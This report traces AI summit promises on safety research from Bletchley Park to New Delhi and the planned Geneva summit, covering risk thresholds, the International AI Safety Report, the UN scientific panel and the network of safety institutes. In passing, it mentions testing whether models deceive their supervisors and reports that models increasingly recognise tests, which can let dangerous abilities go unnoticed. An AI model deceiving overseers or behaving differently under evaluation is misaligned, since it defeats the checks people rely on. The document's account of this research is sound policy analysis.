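# AI summit commitments on safety research and how to track whether they are met

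## What are the AI summits, and what kinds of promise do they produce?

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers and technology companies discuss artificial intelligence and issue joint texts on it. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. The summits are not based on a treaty. Each host picks the theme, leads the drafting and hands over to the next host.

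Governments and companies have made promises about AI safety at these meetings, including to do research and share it. None of the promises is legally binding, and no court or inspectorate is responsible for checking them. Anyone who wants to know whether a signatory (a government or company that endorsed a summit text) kept its promises has to work it out from public evidence.

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

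Rishi Sunak's government held the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused narrowly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and on the possibility that misuse or loss of control of these models could do catastrophic harm. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

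South Korea and Britain co-hosted a smaller follow-up, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. China Daily reported that leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The summit's title no longer included "safety", and the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one text, and ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed another, but China signed neither. Both texts appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

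France renamed the summit again, calling it the AI Action Summit, and hosted participants from more than 100 countries in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. India co-chaired it, according to ThePrint. The copy of the closing statement published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. This time China signed, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the London defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes the British complaint that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. Observers attributed the American refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity.

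Ó hÉigeartaigh writes as a disappointed supporter of the Bletchley agenda, so his tone needs some discounting, but his account suggests that companies' safety policies were a low priority for the host of the Paris summit. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish those policies by the time of the Paris summit. The host focused on investment, and the participating organisations hurriedly arranged sessions on the policies off site, in hotels around Paris.

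India's AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The summit's seven "chakras", or pillars, included skills, access to computing and energy efficiency. Its declaration, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the summit's main achievement, does not contain the words "safety" or "frontier". The United States and China both endorsed it, and Britain rejoined the signatories.

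Counts of the New Delhi endorsers vary. Gulf Daily News reported 86 countries and two international organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU. The list on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a United Nations fund for farming. Names get added after the event, so a count of signatories is accurate only for the day it was made.

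The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift in the summits' focus from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact at New Delhi. Whether that is a loss depends on what one wanted from the summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the Paris organisers removed the subject that gave the series its purpose. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* argues that the early agenda was too narrow and welcomes the wider one, but still finds New Delhi's governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". Either way, the shift makes promises harder to follow up, because a promise made under one theme tends to fall due under another, at a summit whose host did not ask for it.

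The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the next one in 2028, according to the Emirati state news agency's announcement in Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). Impatience with declarations was a main finding of the consultations behind ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), and the Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey wrote in November that Geneva must not end with just a nice group photo (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*).

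### What the safety promises are about

Frontier AI is a relative term. At Bletchley, governments defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, plus some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. The companies at Seoul used nearly the same wording but left out the specialised systems. Under this definition, the models that worried ministers in 2023 stopped counting as frontier AI long ago. A company that falls behind its rivals could also argue that its promises no longer apply, because the Seoul text covers only frontier models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) instead defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could pose severe risks to public safety, which would keep an old but dangerous model in scope. But signatories accepted the relative definition,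 so that is the one to hold them to.

AI safety science is research that measures the dangerous abilities and behaviour of AI systems and tests ways to reduce their risks. A typical experiment might examine whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. Ministers at the Seoul summit named both as possible sources of severe risk. Other work checks whether a safeguard holds when skilled people try to break it.

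Much of this work happens in AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and do or fund safety research. Britain launched its institute at the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) set out the first milestone, which was to have tests ready in time for the next generation of models. Some institutes have since changed their names, including the British one, which is now the AI Security Institute. An institute that wants to test a model before release needs the developer to give it access, and where no law requires this, the institute relies on the developer's promise to do so.

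A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from its models. The central part is a set of thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company says it will act. For instance, a framework might state that if a model can do most of the work of a skilled hacker, the company will lock down the model's files and add safeguards before releasing it. The companies at the Seoul summit promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

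### Who makes each promise, and what holds them to it

The best-known summit texts are declarations, joint political texts that governments endorse. The Paris text is called a "statement" but is the same kind of document. Endorsing one puts only a government's reputation at stake. Parliaments don't ratify it, a government that ignores it breaks no law, and the texts contain no procedure for other signatories to complain. Several participants at Bletchley welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty, which would bind the states that ratified it, but in their own declaration the participants kept to verbs such as "resolve" and "encourage". At New Delhi, governments mostly "take note" of initiatives, several of which the text labels voluntary and non-binding.

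Ministerial statements come from a lower political level and can be more detailed. At Seoul, the leaders' declaration had eleven signatories and ran to nine short paragraphs. The ministers' statement had 28 signatories and included details such as which model abilities might count as a severe risk. In one case the ministers also gave a deadline, saying they hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by the Paris summit, but they called this an "ambition", which they could miss with no consequence beyond embarrassment.

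The eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration attached a statement of intent devoted to cooperation on AI safety science. In it, the governments said that they "intend to coordinate" and that they share an ambition to build an international network. Officials in the safety institutes can cite such a statement as their mandate when they ask for time and money. Outsiders have little to check, because it is hard to show that a government did not have the intentions it stated.

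A chair's statement is weaker evidence of who agreed to what, because the host writes it to record the outcome of a session. The Bletchley statement on safety testing covers ten countries, the EU and ten named companies, and the chair's summary of the summit records that the companies would support independent testing of their next models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access. The consequence was press coverage, in which Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and printed the line that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The article mentions no penalty, and the Bletchley text provides for none.

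Companies have also made commitments under their own names. The main set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to them at first, including Amazon, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20. The British and Korean governments announced the commitments but did not turn them into a contract, so they rest on each company's public promise. The text does include one item with a deliverable and a deadline, which is to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. At New Delhi, a partly different group of companies made two further voluntary promises, to better measure how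 people use AI in the economy and to test AI systems across languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Indian developers such as Sarvam AI in that group, alongside Google and Anthropic.

Signing carries some weight. Britain and the United States refused to sign at Paris, which would have been strange if the text meant nothing. Voluntary promises can also become binding. Several participants at Bletchley already thought that such promises would eventually need a legal footing, and by late 2025 legislation was using company safety frameworks as a point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Where that happens, a company that drops its framework may have to answer to a regulator as well as the press.

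### Done, done well, and done because of the promise

People who ask whether a signatory kept a summit promise may want to know whether it did what it promised, whether it did it well, or whether it did it because of the promise. Each question needs different evidence.

Suppose the government of Ruritania promises at a summit that its AI safety institute will publish, before the next summit, a test of whether frontier models can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. This promise is a deliverable, meaning a named product due from a named party by a stated date. Anyone can check whether Ruritania kept it by finding the report on the institute's website and looking at its date. People might still disagree if the institute published two weeks late, or showed the results to ministers and released only a summary, but most would settle such cases quickly and without technical training.

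Now suppose the report comes out on time, but the institute tested only two models, both more than a year old and well behind the frontier, on five tasks that it has not released. Ruritania can say that it published a test. A specialist would answer that the test reveals little about current models and that nobody else can repeat it. Judging quality takes expertise and an agreed standard, and reasonable judges will differ. With real promises, too, it is easier to check that a document was published than to judge its quality. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, so publication alone does not distinguish between them. To assess what the frameworks contained, the study needed 780 separate judgements, 65 for each company.

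The hardest question is whether the promise caused the work. The Ruritanian institute may have budgeted for the hospital test eighteen months earlier, and the minister may have chosen it for the speech because it was certain to be ready. In that case, the government would have kept its promise without the promise changing anything. To check, it would help to have the institute's earlier work plans and some idea of what similar institutes did in countries that made no promise. A sudden change in funding or timetable just after the summit would suggest that the promise did have an effect.

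The evaluation group METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed safety policies of the kind that signatories promised at Seoul, so it is hard to credit the Seoul commitments with those policies. The summits may still have had an effect. Seven developers published safety policies on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit opened. The approaching summit is a plausible reason for the timing, in which case it changed what companies did before anyone had signed anything.

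Even a broken promise can have effects. Ruritania might hire ten good testers to prepare the hospital study it promised, miss the deadline, and still end up with a far stronger institute than it would otherwise have had. A tracker, which is a public record comparing what signatories promised with what they have done, would correctly list the study as missing but leave out the ten testers.

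## What have governments promised about AI safety research?

Governments have endorsed five main texts at the four AI summits so far, plus an annex at Seoul. Most of their promises about safety research are in a handful of sentences. The strength of each promise depends partly on its verb. A government that "resolves to support" research has promised more than one that "takes note" of it, but even a firm verb means little if nobody can tell what task it refers to.

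### From "resolve" to "take note"

In the Bletchley Park declaration, published by the UK government, governments "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety. "Resolve" is a firm verb, but the task is loosely described. The network was to include existing collaborations as well as new ones, so a government could keep the promise by pointing to a programme it already ran. The signatories also resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. The easiest line to check is the last one, in which they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which they did in Seoul.

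A smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further on the second day at Bletchley. According to the chair's statement on safety testing, which the UK government issued afterwards, they "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in public testing and safety research. This is the only sentence in the summit texts that mentions investing public money in safety research. It gives no sum, and a government short of money could spend nothing and stay within the wording. The group also planned to share test results with the countries where a model would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", and to look into lending each other staff.

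Six months later, the same eleven parties signed the leaders' text at Seoul, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In it they "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand safety institutes. They also "strive to promote cooperation on safety research", a pledge that is hard to break because it only commits them to trying.

The annex to that declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), contains the fullest list of ways governments might cooperate on the science. They could share information about models' abilities and risks, monitor incidents, build tests and data sets together, and pool technical resources. But the signatories wrote that their steps "may include" these things, so each one is optional. They also intended to coordinate their efforts to "report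 progress", without saying to whom or when.

The ministers who met the next day were more practical. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate". An evaluation dataset is a set of questions or tasks for testing a model, which one institute could send to another. The ministers also planned to work together on guidelines for safety testing and to identify thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. They resolved to advance future scientific reports on AI risk. "Plan" is a weaker verb than "resolve", but these plans are easier to check than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

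At the Paris summit, governments mostly acknowledged earlier work on AI safety and promised little that was new. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a near-final text that matches the adopted one almost word for word. In it, governments "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Their only new promises on safety are to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to "continue the work on AI transparency". They were more concrete about other kinds of research, such as a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs and an observatory on its energy use with the International Energy Agency. They named four events for following up on their commitments, including a summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference, but none belongs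 to the AI summit series.

In the official text of the New Delhi Declaration, published on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs, the governments "take note" six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The passage on the Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform for technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices, comes closest to a promise about safety research. The governments "recognize the development of" this platform but do not commit to building it, funding it or contributing material to it.

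### Who, what, when, with what money

The table sets out the main research promises. A dash marks an empty cell, where the signatories named nothing.

| Who | Will do what | By when | With what money | Shown by what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 countries and the EU (Bletchley Declaration, 2023) | Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | — | — | — |
| Ten countries and the EU (Bletchley leaders' session, 2023) | Invest in public testing and safety research | — | Investment of no stated size, "depending on their circumstances" | — |
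| The same eleven (Bletchley leaders' session, 2023) | Share test results with countries where a model will be in use | — | — | — |
| United Kingdom (Bletchley leaders' session, 2023) | Have its safety institute's tests ready | In time for the next generation of models, some due in 2024 | — | — |
| Ten countries and the EU (Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024) | Coordinate safety research and develop an international network | — | — | "Report progress", to no named reader |
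| 27 countries and the EU (Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024) | Share best practices and evaluation datasets; establish testing guidelines | — | — | The guidelines |
| The same 28 (Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024) | Advance scientific reports on AI risk | First full report before the Paris summit | — | The published report |
| The same 28 (Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024) | Identify thresholds for severe risk | Before the Paris summit, as an "ambition" | — | Proposals "for consideration" |
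| 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (Paris statement, 2025) | Keep addressing risks to information integrity; continue work on transparency | — | — | — |
| 90 countries, the EU and IFAD (New Delhi Declaration, 2026) | "Recognize" the Trusted AI Commons | — | — | The platform, with no named operator |

The money column contains no figures. Governments do fund safety research, but they set the amounts in national budgets, and an outsider cannot link a budget line to a summit commitment that names no sum.

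The other columns have more entries for Seoul than for Bletchley or the later summits. The only date set at Bletchley was Britain's, for its own institute. Two dates were set at Seoul, where signatories also first mentioned something that an outsider could ask to see. No promise about safety research since Seoul has a date. The evidence cell for New Delhi has an entry only because the platform would be visible if it existed, but the governments did not promise that it would exist.

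Britain's promise is also the only one in the table for which a single government is responsible. Groups of eleven or more made the others, so if a group of 28 shares no datasets, no particular member has broken its promise.

The table gives little evidence that its empty cells are due to the growing number of signatories. Eleven parties signed the Seoul Statement of Intent and set no dates, and the next day 28 parties set two. The table therefore also gives little support to an idea raised in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), that an informal group of the most advanced AI nations could decide more efficiently and produce more tangible outcomes.

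The ministers set deadlines for two promises, a scientific report and thresholds, and the outcomes differed. The report came out in time for the Paris summit, and the series has since continued with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### What became of the thresholds for severe risk

The ministers wrote at Seoul that they planned to work with companies, campaigners and academics to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would become severely risky without suitable safeguards, and to define which abilities of a model could create that much danger. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in France, less than nine months later.

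The subject of the sentence is "we", so all 28 signatories were to act. The ministers did not name a lead government, set up a working group, or say who would consider the proposals.

The UK government and the press made the promise sound stronger than it was. The government's press release that day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", though the word "shared" is not in the ministers' sentence. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, did not mention proposals and said that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Computer Weekly put "red lines" in its headline. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses "red line" to mean an ability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. The ministers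 had described something milder, a level of risk that safeguards could bring back down.

Specialists also read the plan generously. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treated it as agreed that states would define thresholds and decide how to respond at each one. Later summits could then turn these agreements into standards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency began with limited safeguards in the 1950s and later extended them.

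Most of the visible work came from the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries that does policy research for its members. The ministers had not mentioned it in connection with thresholds. It held a public consultation from 26 July to 10 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds* (2024). The OECD's *Seeking your views* lists the questions, which were basic ones such as whether computing power is a suitable measure, what other thresholds might be valuable, and what should happen to a system that exceeds one. Forty-five participants contributed.

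In September and October, Schuett and colleagues, a team from the OECD and several research institutes, then surveyed experts from government, business, academia and civil society on how far they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part. They broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and that authorities should be able to enforce them. They also thought developers should disclose publicly when a model crosses a threshold, but did not agree on what else developers should do then, or on how to justify any particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have nudged participants towards assuming so.

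The team presented early results to an OECD expert group on 14 November 2024. Some members were unconvinced, according to the OECD (2025) summary of the meeting. They suggested that a threshold makes sense where danger rises steeply past a certain point, as it does with the speed of a car, but may not suit other cases. Others pointed to the gap between what researchers know how to measure and what they would like to measure.

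Three months before the Paris summit, there was research that could inform proposals, but there were no proposals. Anne Bouverot, the French envoy for AI, had said that the summit would concentrate on deliverables and not on further voluntary commitments. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, took up her point in *AI risk thresholds* and urged the Seoul signatories to agree in Paris on first steps towards international thresholds.

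The Paris summit addressed thresholds for frontier AI in a two-hour panel discussion held by the OECD and the British safety institute. It took place on the morning of 7 February 2025, three days before the main summit, at an engineering school in Palaiseau, outside the city. The programme in OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear safety division of an OECD agency. It also lists the Seoul ministers' ambition as one of several recent initiatives on the subject. No part of the programme was set aside for considering proposals from governments.

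The organisers' account of the session, OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposes no threshold but explains some of the difficulty of setting one. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model, because the systems keep changing, have a short record of accidents and can serve almost any purpose. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The organisers wrote that the discussions in Paris "started this urgent process", although ministers had hoped to have the work ready by then. They closed with a list of open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold, and an email address at the British technology ministry for anyone working on them.

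Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains the word "threshold". The survey team published its full results in August 2025 and still found it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

Outside the summits, some governments have put thresholds into their own rules, but these are mostly compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Regulators like them because they can apply them before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Belfield counted a US executive order and the EU's AI Act among the rules that used one. The US threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's is 10²⁵. Neither resulted from the ministers' work at Seoul, since President Biden signed the order in October 2023 and the EU had settled the text of its Act before the summit. President Trump revoked the US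 order in January 2025.

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely. The ministers wanted to know at what point the risk becomes severe, and most of the surveyed experts thought that compute alone could not determine this. Schuett and colleagues also mention that thresholds play a key part in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission completed in 2025. The code applies only in the EU. Elsewhere, the thresholds closest to the ministers' description are those companies have written for themselves, usually for hacking, models acting on their own, and help with weapons of mass destruction.

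The governments promised only an ambition, so they can say they kept their promise. Judged as a deliverable, it failed, because the deadline passed and the record contains a survey, a consultation and a panel, but no proposal from the signatories. The promise may still have had an effect. The OECD opened its consultation nine weeks after Seoul, and it might not have chosen the subject, or found a partner in the British institute, if ministers had not put thresholds on the agenda.

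### Loss of focus, or a wider agenda

The disappearance of thresholds is part of a broader decline in how much the summit texts say about safety. The body of the Bletchley Declaration uses the word "safety" twelve times. At Seoul, the ministers divided thirteen paragraphs between safety, innovation and inclusivity, and gave six to safety. The Paris text has one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" and uses the word four times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit. The New Delhi text never uses "safety", and CEPA's *AI Summitry* points out that it never uses "risk" either.

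Counting words is a crude method, and the New Delhi text has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" that covers some of the same topics. Comparing two similar phrases is more informative. At Bletchley, governments wrote that deepening their understanding of "potential risks", and of how to address them, was "especially urgent". At New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

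Critics say the Paris summit lost its focus on safety. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticizes the French hosts for moving the international scientific report to a side event while company executives took the main stage. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads that report, said that leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed its chance, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* is more measured but describes the same change from safety to "action", which in practice meant getting people to use AI.

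Others think the summits matured. A commentary published on eTrade for all, a site about digital trade and development, calls Paris a success because it moved the debate away from Bletchley's preoccupation with risk and towards innovation and the public good. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says that New Delhi shifted attention to the spread of AI and its results for development, and that the American endorsement suggests Washington may still support voluntary cooperation. A Carnegie Endowment podcast guest who attended all four summits says European governments also had a motive for the change, because by 2025 few of them wanted the world to see them only as regulators.

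This argument has some merit. A text for 92 parties was bound to cover more subjects than one for 29. Suriname and the Seychelles endorsed the New Delhi text, and a promise to test frontier models would mean little to a country with no frontier developer or safety institute. Affordable access to computing matters more to them.

But widening an agenda does not require removing a subject. The Bletchley Declaration already covered development and the digital divide as well as frontier risk. A sentence about testing dangerous capabilities, even one that only took note of the work, would have fit within New Delhi's seven pillars. Newcomers alone do not explain the omission either, because most of the governments that made the promises at Seoul also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. They include all eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent and every signatory of the Seoul Ministerial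 Statement except Nigeria and Türkiye.

Governments have not withdrawn the plans they made at Bletchley and Seoul to share datasets, write testing guidelines and identify thresholds, but no later summit text reports on them. The New Delhi text does not mention either summit.

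## What has scientific cooperation between countries produced?

The later summits did not report on the research plans from Bletchley and Seoul, but some of the work went ahead. Since 2023, scientists and officials have published two full editions of an international report on AI risks, run three joint tests of AI models and written a guide to good testing practice. The United Nations has set up its own scientific panel. Researchers from China and the West have also met outside government and signed proposals that go further than any summit text.

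### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, and contains no new experiments. Governments at Bletchley asked for the report, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing each report. Every country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, and the UN nominates one more. Bengio chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree on a passage, Bengio decides, and a member who still objects can ask for the objection to be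 recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The rules do not allow policy recommendations.

Governments can therefore give their views but cannot veto findings. They have more power over the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, because they approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's rules allow a faster process and prevent a government from removing a finding it dislikes. The drawback is that no government has endorsed the findings, so any government can ignore them without contradicting itself.

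More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society read a consolidated draft. The listed reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Developers could therefore comment on an account of the risks from their own products, but the writers alone decided which comments to accept.

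The Chinese government nominated a panel member. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and one of the writers, Kwan Yee Ng, came from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. The list of company reviewers includes no Chinese developer, although Zhipu had signed the company commitments at Seoul.

The American government has dropped out of the panel for the International AI Safety Report. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) listed 30 countries on the panel. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed 29, without the United States, although its attendance at Bletchley entitled it to a seat. Many Americans worked on the report as individuals. But panel members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's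 *International AI Safety Report* membership list, and the United States now has no member to do this.

Under the rules, two publications were due in 2024. Bengio's team finished an interim version in May, the month of the Seoul summit. The first full report was due in the last quarter but came out on 29 January 2025. This was twelve days before the Paris summit, so it still met the deadline ministers had set at Seoul. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second full report came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

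The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable models. Bengio's team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which were in the first edition. They explain that the evidence is thinnest on emerging risks and that the UN's new panel would cover the broader effects.

Much of the 2026 edition is about what is still unknown. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in bad policies, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late. Part of the difficulty is an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be after release. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

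There are also no systematic figures on how common AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are, and it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still holds back someone who uses a model to pursue a biological weapon. Developers could fill some of these gaps but have commercial reasons to keep what they know private.

A yearly report on this subject also goes out of date quickly. The report covered only evidence published before December 2025. It said that AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision, could reliably complete coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. In July 2026 the UN panel cited a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the half-hour figure was out of date before mid-2026.

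It is hard to show that governments act on the report. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, praised its attention to "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" safety commitments. But the New Delhi Declaration, which came out of the summit India hosted, does not mention thresholds.

### The UN's scientific panel

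The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The commitment to create it came from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, not from a summit. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to three-year terms. They first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic fund, gave money or other support.

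The panel's members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They include two people from China, two from the United States and one from Russia. Some members also work on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, and two of his senior advisers on the report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members.

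The panel's remit is wider than that of Bengio's International AI Safety Report in most respects. Its members examine jobs, schools, human rights, children and languages as well as loss of control. In one example, a translation system working in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". But the General Assembly excluded military AI, and the panel treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its remit where it touches military matters. The International AI Safety Report has more on AI and biological weapons, including a section on the subject.

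The panel also handles disagreement differently, with its members stating that the text reflects a broad consensus and that nobody has to endorse every point. That let 40 people finish a report in three months, but readers cannot tell from a general disclaimer who disagreed about what.

The United Nations (2026) called the result "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Bengio's first full report came out seventeen months earlier, with advisers from some 30 countries, so "first" is fair only if "global" means that every UN member had a vote on who took part. The panel also took the idea of the evidence dilemma from this earlier work, citing the 2026 edition.

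The panel's most useful finding for anyone following summit promises is that instruments for governing AI rarely measure real-world effects. Its members counted more than 40 types of instrument, including laws, standards and voluntary commitments by developers, and warned that governance without good measurement risks becoming symbolic. They describe the summits and other existing venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggest a UN platform as one remedy. As a UN body, the panel has an obvious interest in that suggestion, but its criticism of the summits is consistent with their record.

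Researchers already use the two reports together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites both in a single note. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) shows that this leading Chinese university was discussing the UN report within a week of its release. The panel will present its findings to governments each year at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

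### The network of AI safety institutes

Unlike Bengio's team and the UN panel, which review other people's research, the AI safety institutes test models themselves. In November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed a network to do some of this testing together. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement of Intent.

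The network's membership does not quite match the list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy signed the Statement of Intent but were not founding members, and Kenya joined without having signed it. The other founders were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China has never been a member. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own safety test, ForesightSafety Bench, but none of the network's exercises has checked whether Chinese and British testers would give the same model the same score.

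The members set themselves four aims: to advance research, develop common testing practices, agree on how to interpret test results, and include countries at all levels of development. Each aim contains the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the institutes were as cautious as the ministers who had sent them. NIST, the American standards agency, listed more than $11 million in funding for research on synthetic content (text, pictures and sound made by AI) in a fact sheet on the network's launch. The summit texts contain no comparable figure, but this money was for detecting and managing AI-generated material, which is a different task from testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

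In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", as the summit titles had done since Seoul. It describes the joint work accurately, since all three tests had been mainly about method. But in 2024 the institutes had also said they aimed to "suggest solutions" to the risks, which measurement alone does not provide.

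The United States refused to sign the declaration at Paris and has no nominee on Bengio's panel, but it has stayed in the network. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI's account of the network's meeting in Seoul that year, still lists it as a member. The American government apparently finds an exchange of methods between technical staff easier to accept than a declaration.

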